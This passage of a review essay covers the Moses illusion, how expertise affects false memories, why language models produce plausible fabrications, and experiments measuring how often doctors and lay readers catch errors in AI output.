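Partial matching also explains why the illusion grows stronger when more of the other words in the question fit the story. If the error comes from the comparison, refreshing people's memory of the facts shouldn't prevent it. Reder and Kusbit had participants study sentences such as one saying that Clark Kent becomes Superman when he changes in a phone booth, and later asked about him changing in a *toll* booth. Büttner reports that studying the facts made people faster and more accurate in general, but gave them no particular advantage in spotting the distortions.

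The account explains after the fact why Moses passes and Nixon doesn't, but it gives no threshold for how good a match has to be, so it can't predict whether, say, Goliath will pass. For AI review, it is mainly useful because it would explain why reviewers don't check an expected detail against a source they have open. The detail would already have passed the rough match.

### Quick answers and second thoughts

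Many psychologists have explained the Moses illusion as an error of fast intuition that takes slow deliberation to correct. Some even use similar questions to measure how inclined people are to think carefully. If they are right, people in a hurry should rarely catch the error.

Beucler and colleagues tested this idea by comparing quick answers with considered ones. In their first experiment, 100 people answered 20 questions, ten of them distorted. Before each question they memorised a pattern of four crosses in a grid, then had five seconds to answer while keeping the pattern in mind, which left little time or attention for deliberation. They then answered the same question again without a time limit or a pattern to remember. The second experiment cut the time to four seconds and used a harder pattern. The third went back to the easier conditions but used different questions for the quick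 and the considered answers.

| Share of distorted questions that people caught | Quick answer | Considered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 20% | 36% |
| Experiment 2 (less time, harder pattern) | 13% | 34% |
| Experiment 3, close substitutes (Moses) | 14% | 30% |
| Experiment 3, distant substitutes (Goliath) | 29% | 47% |

People clearly did better with time to think, but some caught the error at once. When people's considered answer was right, their quick answer had already been right 46% of the time in the first experiment and 28% in the second. Those who were fooled also seemed somewhat aware that something was wrong. In the first experiment, average confidence was 72% for quick wrong answers, compared with 90% for correct answers to sound questions.

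Beucler and colleagues conclude that a distorted question triggers two intuitions at once, one towards "two" and one towards Noah, and that the stronger one determines the answer. They think even the careful inspection in Reder's second stage can happen intuitively.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such questions to measure deliberation, but less of a problem for the partial-matching account. Five seconds is enough to read a short question and glance back at a word, and the share of immediate successes fell considerably when the researchers allowed only four. A match that barely passes might also leave a reader slightly uneasy, which would explain the lower confidence. The two accounts mostly disagree about how much effort the second stage takes.

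Even in their considered answers, people missed about two thirds of the errors in the first two experiments, though they had seen the question twice, knew that some questions were impossible, and had unlimited time. This suggests that telling reviewers to slow down would help somewhat but leave most such errors uncaught.

Reviewers' own doubts are only a weak signal of these errors. Doubt does seem to prompt a second look, since the quick answers that people later corrected were ones they had been unsure of. But in the first experiment, people's confidence averaged 72% when they missed a distortion, compared with only 40% when they got a sound question wrong. They were also about as confident after missing Goliath (73%) as after missing Moses (74%).

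### What makes readers notice more

Bottoms and colleagues varied how many of the questions contained an error, and participants caught a larger share of the errors when there were more of them. If this carries over to AI output, reviewers will catch a smaller share of a model's errors when the model makes fewer. But the higher detection rate could also just mean that frequent errors make people readier to object to everything.

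Paying people for accuracy helps surprisingly little. Speckmann and Unkelbach ran two experiments with a total of 613 students. Some students won 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one. At the higher rate, they could earn up to €12 on top of a flat €4. Students with no money at stake gave the illusory answer to 45% of distorted questions, compared with 39% for those playing for 30 cents. The trend was reliable in the first experiment and in the combined data, but not in the second experiment alone.

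Even that small improvement wasn't really better detection. The students playing for 30 cents chose "don't know" more often, which carried no penalty, and correctly objected to only slightly more of the distorted questions than the unpaid students did (46%, compared with 44%). Both groups objected to 11% of the sound questions, and each had a sensitivity of about 1.1. So laziness probably doesn't explain the illusion, at least among students who know that some questions are faulty.

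The task makes more difference. When Erickson and Mattson turned their questions into statements for people to judge true or false, the rate of illusory answers fell from 52.3% to 26.5%. They also moved the wrong name to the start of the sentence, which may explain part of the drop, but Büttner also found more illusions with questions than with statements in her own experiment. One likely reason is that people can answer a question once they get the gist, but have to take in a whole statement to judge it. Reviewing a document is more like judging statements, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. Even at that rate, people missed about one error in four in short sentences about things they knew.

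Readers also miss errors more often when the writer emphasises another part of the sentence. Büttner describes an experiment in which Brédart and Modolo put the wrong name in focus ("It was Moses who...") and people missed it much less often. When the focus was on the two animals instead, people missed the name about as often as in Erickson and Mattson's study. Capitals and underlining had a similar effect. Baker and Wagner wrote sentences about bloodletting with "rats" in place of "leeches", and readers missed the error more often in a subordinate clause than in the main clause. An invented detail would likewise be easier to miss if a summary mentioned it only in passing.

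Some of these remedies also increase false alarms. Before one experiment, Kamas, Reder and Ayers had people study the true facts with the key word in capitals, as in "NOAH took two animals of each kind on the Ark". Those people later caught more distortions but also objected to more sound questions, so they had become more suspicious without getting better at telling distorted questions from sound ones. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans told participants to aim for accuracy and forget about speed, and those participants also caught more errors and raised more false alarms.

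Making text harder to read can help people catch errors, but it has a similar drawback. Song and Schwarz gave 32 students the Moses question in either plain black Arial or a grey script typeface that was harder to read. In Arial, 15 of 17 students (88%) missed the error and answered "two", compared with 8 of 15 (53%) in the script. But the script also reduced correct answers to a sound question, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks and pocket knives, from 88% to 53%. In a second experiment, 60 students answered a question about Joshua being swallowed (it was Jonah), and again fewer missed the error in the harder typeface, 23% compared with 47%.

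Song and Schwarz think that hard-to-read text feels less familiar, which makes people distrust the first answer that comes to mind, whether or not it is right. The experiments are small, and each student saw only one distorted question, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But if the explanation is right, the smooth prose of language models should make reviewers more willing to trust their first impression. Printing the text in a hard-to-read typeface would be a poor remedy, because reviewers would also distrust first impressions that are correct.

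### Experts in their own field

Most of these studies used trivia questions to test students or people recruited online. Experts have much firmer knowledge of their field and use it every day, so a historian might notice a historical error as easily as most people notice the error in a question that puts Nixon on the ark.

Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested this in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, with graduate students in biology and in history. Both groups answered questions from both fields while watching for errors. One question was about the US state where the forty-niners searched for oil (they were looking for gold). Each group served as the novices for the other group's subject, so a difference between the fields can't come from one group being more careful.

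The students fell for fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later. But they still missed some, even when Cantor and Marsh bolded and underlined them. They probably saw the underlined words. Cantor and Marsh suggest that people, experts included, often judge whether something is true by a shortcut, such as whether it seems to fit, without retrieving the fact. The shortcut usually gives the right answer, so even people who know the fact well keep using it.

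In that experiment, people compared a sentence with what they knew about the world. Remembering what a particular text said is a different task, and expertise seems to have a drawback there. For *The Dark Side of Expertise*, Castel, McCabe and colleagues (2007) showed 40 undergraduates the names of eleven animals, such as dolphins, broncos and ravens, for one second each. All eleven are also names of American football teams. The researchers left out eagles, panthers and cardinals, which are also team names. After ten minutes of another task, the students wrote down the animals they could remember. They did the same with a list of body parts, and at the end took a 30-question football quiz.

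The half of the group that scored higher on the quiz remembered more of the animals but also wrongly added more of the three missing ones. On the list of body parts, the two halves remembered and wrongly added about the same number, so the football fans didn't have better or worse memories overall. The result resembles that of a DRM list whose associations come from a hobby. However, the better half of 40 undergraduates are experts only in a loose sense, and the experiment can't show whether they remembered the animals they wrote down or guessed them. A fan who simply listed every animal among the team names would have been right about eleven of the fourteen.

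A larger study, with 489 people, found something similar for news. *Knowing too much* (Deasy, 2016), a University College Dublin press release, describes how Ciara Greene and Anthony O'Connell asked people about four news events on the topic that interested them most and four on the topic that interested them least. One event in each set was invented. A quarter of the participants remembered the invented event on their favourite topic, and a tenth remembered the one on their least favourite. People who knew more about a topic were also almost twice as likely to remember things that hadn't happened. But the researchers measured knowledge by counting how many of the real events a person remembered, so someone who claimed to remember almost everything would look both knowledgeable and prone to false memories.

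Johnson, Simpson and Brady (2025) directly challenged Castel's conclusion in *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise*. They gave fans of American football and of ice hockey a recognition test with team logos from both sports. Like Castel and colleagues, they found more false alarms in the fans' own sport. But they also used an ROC analysis, which compares hits and false alarms across the whole range of possible criteria, and found that the fans' memory was equally strong for both sports. Fans were just more willing to call a logo from their own sport "old", whether or not they had seen it in the experiment.

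Johnson and colleagues attribute this to source confusion. A football fan has seen every team's logo hundreds of times, so they all feel familiar, and the fan can't easily tell whether that feeling comes from the experiment or from years of watching football. To test this, they replaced the logos with photographs of games that the fans had never seen. Without that earlier familiarity, the fans recognised photographs from their own sport *better* than those from the other sport.

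This is a conference presentation rather than a full paper, and it tested recognition of pictures, whereas Castel and colleagues tested recall of words. Its explanation still fits their result well, because the football fans in their study produced more right names and more wrong ones. Experts probably make these errors because they mix up where a piece of knowledge came from, and their memory for new material may well be better than a novice's.

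### What an expert reviewer gains and risks

Experts should have the clearest advantage when an error contradicts something they already know. A historian is more likely than a biologist to notice the error in a claim that the forty-niners were looking for oil rather than gold, but may still miss it. Errors of this kind are the ones that matter under a factuality rule.

Under a faithfulness rule, the reviewer has to know what the source said, and an expert working from memory runs an extra risk. Suppose a doctor reads a patient's notes in the morning and checks a summary of them in the afternoon. The summary mentions a symptom that usually goes with the patient's illness but isn't in the notes. The symptom will feel familiar because the doctor has seen it in dozens of other patients, and the doctor may mistake that familiarity for a memory of this one. A novice would have fewer memories to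 confuse it with. If Johnson and colleagues are right, the doctor's memory is sound, and the doctor can avoid the error by keeping the notes open and separating what they already know from what the notes say. There is separate evidence on how well real clinicians check AI drafts.

Having the notes open only helps if the doctor checks them. The Moses questions all contradict a fact the reader has in memory, so a careful enough reader could always have caught the error. Many fabrications don't contradict anything the reader knows. An airline manager may know everything about the working hours of ramp agents, but can't know from experience whether the agent in a news story was on overtime that day, and would have to check the article. If the manager has seen a lot of ramp agents work overtime, the detail will seem more believable to the manager than to a novice, and the manager will have less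 reason to look it up.

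## Why do language models produce errors that fit expectations?

A language model learns from text that people wrote, and when it lacks a detail, it tends to supply what such text usually contains. Readers form many of their expectations from the same kinds of text, so the detail a model is most likely to invent is often one a reader would have guessed too, like the overtime in the ramp agent's story.

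### A gap and its likely fillers

A model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities come mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model predicts each token of a large body of text from the tokens before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. If 100 stories look alike up to a certain point and 30 of them mention overtime next, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives overtime a probability of 30%.

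Suppose a model is summarising the ramp agent's story and has written "At the time of the mistake, he had been working". With invented probabilities, the options might look like this:

| Next phrase | Probability | In the article? |
|---|---|---|
| since 5 a.m. | 45% | Yes |
| overtime | 30% | No |
| a double shift | 15% | No |
| alone | 9.9% | No |
| as a fencing coach | 0.1% | No |

A random draw would produce a fabrication 55% of the time, but only about one in 550 of those fabrications would mention fencing. This is because typical phrases have high probabilities whether or not they are true of this man, not because the procedure favours believable errors. Always taking the most probable phrase would give the right answer here, but if the article had left out the start time, the same rule would produce "overtime" every time.

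An invented detail also becomes part of the text that the model continues. Once a summary mentions overtime, exhaustion becomes a more likely next topic. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) includes this snowballing among the causes of fabrication. Snowballing might explain why the real summary described the agent as both working overtime and exhausted.

### Why models guess

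*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from OpenAI, explains why models often guess at missing facts where a careful writer would leave a gap. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

Their argument compares writing statements with judging them. Take a set of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random plausible errors, and use the model to sort them. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

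error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

The model can misclassify a statement in two ways, and both lead to false output. If it rates an error as valid, that error has a probability above 1/E, so the model will sometimes write it. If it rates a true statement as an error, it has given that statement too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability goes to other low-rated statements, nearly all of them false. The factor of 2 arises because true statements and errors each make up only half of the test.

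A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know"), so the ratio of valid answers to errors, V/E, is about .005. If the training text never gave the date, the model sorts valid answers from errors hardly better than chance, and the formula gives an error rate close to 1. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a standard estimate of how much is missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

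This can't be the whole explanation. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which made an earlier version of the argument, found no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear repeatedly in the training data. It gave references to published articles as an example of such facts, yet invented references are among the best-known fabrications.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues stress that fabrication is not inevitable after pretraining. They blame its persistence on how developers grade models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a penalty for wrong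 answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

The theorem explains why models make errors, but it explains little about why the errors are believable, because it considers only plausible statements. A birthday of 15 June is plausible, for example, but no reader would expect it more than 16 June. The same paper has a better example of an expected error. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. Someone who knew Kalai's field might have guessed the invented title.

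### When a strong association wins

Models also make errors when they have the information to answer correctly. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines one such failure, knowledge overshadowing, in which a prompt sets two conditions and the model answers much as if it had read only one. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a Qwen model for a very famous African researcher in machine learning. "Machine learning" overshadowed "African", and the model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian.

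Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial data that contained no false statements, and varied how far one pattern outnumbered a competing one, from 2:1 to 100:1. The rate at which the common pattern displaced the rare one rose with the logarithm of that ratio, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 raised it about as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. This is good evidence that a model can fabricate even when all its training data is true, if one pattern is much more common than a competing one.

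Sun and colleagues measure such influences phrase by phrase. Their measure of association is

Ψ = log [P(output contains the phrase, given the trigger) / P(output contains the phrase)]

For instance, if a model named Elton John in 1% of its outputs overall but in 5% of those where the prompt mentions *The Lion King* (both percentages are invented), Ψ would be log 5, or about 1.6. In the paper's own example, a model is asked to name a successful singer born in New York. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes Elton John a likelier answer, although he was not born in New York. He wrote songs for the film, and its title is enough to bring up his name, so the "never" makes no difference.

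Under the simplifying assumption that the phrases in a prompt act independently, their influences add up. This makes Ψ fairly similar to backward associative strength in word lists. According to Sun and colleagues, a model fabricates when the prompt's associations with a wrong answer are stronger than those with the right one. The error is confident when the difference is large. If neither answer has strong associations, as with an obscure birthday, the output is close to random.

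*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) tested whether models make errors that fit expectations even when they have the correct facts. The researchers paired similar scientists and wrote 2,925 descriptions, each of which fitted both members of a pair except for one fact that ruled one of them out. The model had to choose which of the two names matched the description. Separate questions checked whether it had the deciding facts.

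Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight set-ups of four model families. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little time to reason, chose wrongly in 24% of cases, and in 61% of those it had answered both factual questions correctly. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight set-ups made no errors. Models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so fame doesn't explain the errors. Hu and colleagues suspect that specific links, such as those between a person and an award or institution, cause them. They can't confirm this because the companies don't publish their training data.

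A second test took its misleading cues from a large collection of human word associations, the same kind of data that researchers use to build DRM lists. Each of its 500 questions described an everyday situation in which a familiar association suggested the wrong action. The four models' error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%. So associations that people report can mislead models too, but because the questions were designed to mislead, the results can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

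### Errors that rewording corrects

Some fabrications may come from missing knowledge and others from knowledge the model fails to apply. In October, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) proposed a test to tell them apart in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again in many versions, changing the wording, the instructions and the randomness of the output, but adding no hints. They then label the error based on the model's answers across all versions.

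| Label | Rule | Share, answer-only instructions | Share, with "I don't know" also invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | At least one version gets the right answer | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | No version gets it, and none expresses doubt | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | No version gets it, but at least one expresses doubt | 2% | 32% |

The shares come from two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which answered trivia and other factual questions from memory. About ten rewordings were enough to make the labels fairly stable.

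Kim and colleagues infer that a semantic illusion involves knowledge the model can reach but applies inconsistently, while a confabulation probably involves knowledge that is absent or out of reach. The two labels roughly match the two explanations above, association and ignorance. Repair methods that rely on uncertainty estimates had an average success rate of about 30% for the semantic illusions they detected and 4% for the confabulations.

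But a single right answer is weak evidence of knowledge. For a typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama 13%. A model that knew nothing and made independent guesses among twenty plausible answers would be right at least once in ten tries 40% of the time, and at least once in thirty tries 79% of the time. Kim and colleagues show that the rewordings give no information about the answer, but this doesn't rule out lucky guesses. They acknowledge that adding rewordings can turn confabulations into semantic illusions, but never the reverse.

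The last column of the table is perhaps the most useful result. When invited to say "I don't know," the model admitted doubt in most of the cases where it had confabulated. Those confident errors came partly from instructions that required an answer, as Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing would predict.

Kim and colleagues take the term "semantic illusion" from the Moses illusion. The name can mislead because a Moses question already contains the error, while the models they study produce errors in answer to sound questions. Their labels also don't show whether an error is schema-consistent. They count any confidently stated answer as plausible, on the grounds that current models are almost always fluent. Their test needs a question with a right answer, so it doesn't cover additions like the overtime, where the model should have written nothing.

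### What real fabrications look like

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) found mostly small distortions when GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European heart guidelines from memory. A second model compared each claim with the guidelines, and the researchers then checked every claim it flagged. A practising doctor confirmed 59 distinct fabrications.

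| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, such as a cut-off or dose | 25 | 42.4% |
| Wrong strength or logic, such as "is recommended" for "should be considered" | 14 | 23.7% |
| Wrong official grade for a recommendation or its evidence | 8 | 13.6% |
| Right advice for the wrong group of patients | 6 | 10.2% |
| Citation of a guideline passage for something it doesn't contain | 6 | 10.2% |

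Software had flagged these 59 errors, so they could differ from the ones it missed. To check, the doctor also reviewed 100 claims the software had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five errors of the same kind. For example, two answers put a threshold for rapid heart rhythms at 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

These errors may not all be schema-consistent. A threshold of 175 is believable mainly because it is close to the correct value, and nobody asked doctors what threshold they would have expected. An upgraded recommendation is a better candidate, since "is recommended" is the usual wording in guidelines. The audit shows that real fabrications can be hard to spot, but it doesn't show that this is because they fit expectations.

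*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) compared conversation summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B with those by BART, a smaller model of an earlier type. In one conversation, Greg and Betsy argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son", which is very likely, but neither of them says so. The researchers called this kind of error circumstantial inference. It made up about 38% of the errors in the two newer models' summaries and 1% of those in BART's.

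People in conversation leave out what they both already know, so a summary that restores it may well be right. Ferracane and colleagues therefore consider some of these inferences reasonable. But they worry that the same kind of inference could add a diagnosis of diabetes to the summary of a medical appointment where the doctor and patient discussed only blood sugar.

### How far the comparison with memory goes

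Some neuroscientists think human memory also fills gaps by generating likely content. *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) describes a computer simulation with two networks. The first represents the hippocampus, a brain structure needed to form new memories of events. This network stores each event after a single exposure, then replays stored events to the second network, which learns to compress each one into a few numbers and rebuild it from those numbers.

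The second network learns what events have in common, so its reconstructions drift towards the typical case. It made handwritten digits look more like standard examples and widened unusually close views of a scene. For the DRM task, Spens and Burgess trained this network on which words occur together in simple stories, then had the whole system store word lists. The system often recalled the missing word, and did so more often when the lists were longer, as people do. The simulation shows that learning which words go together is enough to produce the illusion, though it can't show that the brain works this way.

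Spens and Burgess's system and a language model both rebuild details from learned regularities, and Spens and Burgess suggest that a language model such as GPT-2 could serve as the second network in a later version. But a false memory in their system distorts an event that the system stored, while a language model that invents a birthday has no stored event to distort. In the ramp agent example, the article's exact text was in the model's input while it wrote the summary, so the overtime can't have come from a fading memory.

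The simulated brain also has a safeguard that stores surprising details separately and adds them back at recall, so the parts most likely to drift are the ones it could have predicted anyway. A language model has no separate component for this. Its inventions resemble what its readers expect, which matters more for what reviewers miss than whether people and models make their errors in the same way.

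### Bizarre errors and better models

Models also make errors that nobody would expect. Zhang and colleagues report that a model named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. GPT-4o gave a 50% chance of finding the cat alive in a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment where the cat was already dead when it went into the box. Hu and colleagues mention that many models recommend walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away.

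These answers come from strong associations too. They look absurd to a reader who has taken in the whole prompt because each fits only part of it. A phrase to which a model assigns a high probability isn't always plausible to readers, so researchers will have to ask readers what they expect. Other strange errors have little to do with association. Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and got answers as high as 7. One likely cause is that models process tokens, not letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

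As models improve, absurd errors may disappear first. In Ferracane and colleagues' study, nonsensical text was most common in BART's summaries and absent from GPT-4's. Logical errors fell from over half of all errors in the older models to 17% in the newer ones, while circumstantial inferences became common. Kalai and colleagues note that leading models rarely produce nonsense. Zhang and colleagues found that overshadowing increased with model size, though their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems.

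However, more reasoning also seems to reduce association errors. In Hu and colleagues' test with the scientists, it cut Claude's error rate from 24% to 6% and DeepSeek's from 37% to 11%, although Gemini's rose slightly from 2.5% to 3.2%. The evidence for a shift in the mix of errors is mostly old, and BART and GPT-4 differ in many ways besides quality. A proper test would give successive generations of models the same documents to summarise and have readers rate how expected each error was.

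Plausible errors may have become rarer even if they now make up a larger share of all errors. Suppose an old model makes 50 absurd errors and 50 plausible ones in a set of documents, and its successor makes 5 absurd errors and 20 plausible ones. The plausible share has risen from 50% to 80%, but a reviewer who catches every absurd error and misses every plausible one now lets 20 errors through instead of 50.

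## How often do people catch fabrications in AI output?

In experiments, people catch between about 25% and nearly 90% of the errors in AI output. The rate depends heavily on what they know and whether they have anything to check the output against. Only a few of the experiments compare believable errors with less believable ones, and in those the errors also differ in other ways.

### Doctors checking a draft

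In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 practising primary care doctors 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctors could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained a serious error (Medical Economics, *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*). One had a typo in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last attributed a child's textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

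In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error in each of the four faulty drafts. The average doctor missed two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors, or nine at most, sent each faulty draft without edits. At least four others therefore edited each draft but left the error in, so edits don't prove that a doctor checked the draft.

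The doctors could see the patient's message, so this was partly source-present review. To catch the clot and the ketoacidosis, they had to recognise the signs in the message and notice that the draft did not address them. The message helped less with the vaccine advice, which required up-to-date knowledge.

The ketoacidosis draft is probably the most schema-consistent of the four, because stomach bugs are much more common in children than ketoacidosis. Fifteen doctors missed its error, but at least 13 also missed the typo, which is believable only because it is small. Four errors are too few to compare by type, and none was absurd, so the study can't show whether plausibility made doctors miss them. Two of the four errors were important omissions, which are not fabrications in the usual sense.

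*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* examines software that drafts notes for patients leaving emergency care. The researchers found one fabrication in an audit of 50 drafts, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. The fabrication was schema-consistent because both are ordinary treatments in an emergency department. Of the six physicians who each turned that draft into a finished note, five removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in. That detection rate is encouraging, but it is based on a single error.

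Surveys can't show what share of fabrications doctors catch, because doctors can only report the errors they noticed. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British GPs about the AI scribes they use to document consultations. 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, while 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant, but these estimates would leave out any invented symptom that looked plausible enough to go unnoticed.

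### Judging answers from knowledge alone

People are bad at catching fabrications when the subject is difficult and they have nothing to check against. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI into clinical education*, had ChatGPT-4o answer 386 questions from a Chinese medical exam and explain each answer. Senior doctors found 87 faulty responses, of which 74 had wrong answers and 13 had right answers but flawed explanations.

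The researchers then showed 137 trainee general practitioners at four hospitals a set of responses, half of them sound and half faulty. The trainees marked each response as correct, incorrect or uncertain. They worked in groups at their hospitals, which was meant to stop them looking things up.

Trainees judged 55.0% of the responses correctly on average, barely better than chance. The median trainee accepted 74% of the faulty responses and rejected 14% of the sound ones. Mean sensitivity (d') was 0.39, meaning trainees could hardly tell faulty responses from sound ones. The median rates imply a criterion (c) of about 0.9, meaning they were reluctant to reject responses of either kind.

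Zhou and colleagues' results by difficulty are harder to interpret. As the questions got harder, from simple knowledge to clinical judgement, accuracy fell but sensitivity (d') rose. This can happen if people's response criterion also shifts, but the researchers found no reliable shift.

*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) misquotes a figure from this study as evidence that trainees' accuracy at detecting errors dropped to 44.2% in complex clinical scenarios. That figure was ChatGPT-4o's score on the clinical cases, after the senior doctors had checked its answers. The trainees did detect errors less accurately on those cases, so the misquoted number looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't open the original paper.

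The low scores may have little to do with how plausible the errors were. The trainees were 26 years old on average, and the questions came from an exam for attending physicians, so the trainees may often not have known the right answer. The study didn't check whether they did, as studies of the Moses illusion do, so we can't distinguish trainees who were fooled from those who were guessing.

Training may not help much either. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites a study by Waldock and colleagues in which medical students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy after specific training.

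### Subtle fabrications and blatant ones

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to varying plausibility. For each of 54 general-knowledge questions, GPT-3.5 wrote an accurate answer, one with a subtle fabrication and one with a blatant fabrication. For example, where the right answer was "white", the subtle version said "pale violet hue", and the blatant version said "a brilliant shade of neon green" and described this as a closely guarded secret of the world's space agencies.

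Nahar and colleagues recruited 419 people in the United States online. Each person saw 18 answers, six each of three kinds, and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a fabrication as detected if the person rated it 1 or 2.

| Type of answer | Average rating (5 = completely accurate) | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.99 | 72% |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.21 | 29% |
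| Blatant fabrication | 2.43 | 53% |

People missed 71% of the subtle fabrications and 47% of the blatant ones. A rating of 3 meant "unsure" and counted as a miss, so some of those misses were doubts. But random ratings would have detected 40% of fabrications, and people detected only 29% of the subtle ones, so they must have believed many of them. Everyone saw both kinds, so the gap between subtle and blatant can't come from one group being more suspicious than another.

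This result fits the central hypothesis, but it also fits several other explanations. The blatant answers contained more false material, were further from the truth and used alarming language. A reader might distrust talk of a closely guarded secret without thinking about the colour. The subtle answers also weren't necessarily what people expected. Pale violet is closer to white than neon green is, but hardly anyone would have guessed it. Readers missed it because it was nearly right, just as annotators missed "100 passengers and 5 crew".

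Another problem is that some of the true answers may have been surprising, because the questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Nobody measured how expected any of the answers were, true or false.

People seem to rely on their expectations. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants why they had judged answers false, 58% mentioned logical errors and about as many mentioned a lack of common sense. The most common reason, given by 71%, was that the claims couldn't be verified. Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 computer engineering students a similar question. Just over half of the comments described judging by impression, and the rest described some kind of checking. The most common impression that signaled a fabrication was that the answer seemed inconsistent, illogical or unexpected. One student looked for answers far from the expected one, "even though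 you don't know how to solve it".

Shoufan and Esmaeil point out that anyone who relies on that method will have trouble catching errors that match their expectations. But the students were describing what they think they do, and they could only report fabrications they had caught. Nearly a quarter of the problems they reported were invented references, perhaps because references are easy to look up.

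*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on other cues that have little to do with the content, namely length, formality and the number of citations. Like fluency, these can accompany surprising claims as easily as expected ones, so they can't explain why people would miss expected errors in particular.

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports three experiments in which participants rated how well an AI system detected people for driverless trains. Their ratings depended partly on how plausible the system's mistakes were. But the participants were grading the system, so the results don't show how often they would have overlooked a mistake themselves. Plausibility also varied together with how dangerous a mistake was and where the image came in a sequence.

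### After the picture has gone

People catch most fabrications when the task is simple and they have just seen the evidence. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people a photograph for six seconds. One second after it disappeared, a sentence about it appeared one word at a time, and participants judged whether the sentence matched the photograph. A small Qwen model had written the sentences, half of which contained a fabrication, such as an object that wasn't in the picture or the wrong number of objects.

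Participants judged 84.29% of the 120 sentences correctly. They did best when the model got the relation between objects wrong (91%) and worst when it got an attribute wrong, such as a number or an action (86%), though the differences were not reliable. These figures imply that people missed about 12% of the fabrications and wrongly rejected about 20% of the accurate sentences, which gives a d' of about 2, compared with the trainees' 0.39.

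Zhu and colleagues also used EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp, to find out when the brain responded differently to a false word. When participants caught a fabrication, the word that gave it away produced a stronger response than accurate words did. The difference began about a tenth of a second after the word appeared, at a stage that researchers usually link to attention, and was also present more than half a second later. When participants missed a fabrication, their brain response to it did not differ reliably from their response to accurate words at any stage.

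The researchers then trained software to recognise fabrications from the recordings alone. It could tell sentences with a caught fabrication from accurate ones almost perfectly, even for a person whose recordings it had not been trained on. Its best score was .98, on a scale where 1 is perfect and .5 is chance. For missed fabrications, its best score was .57.

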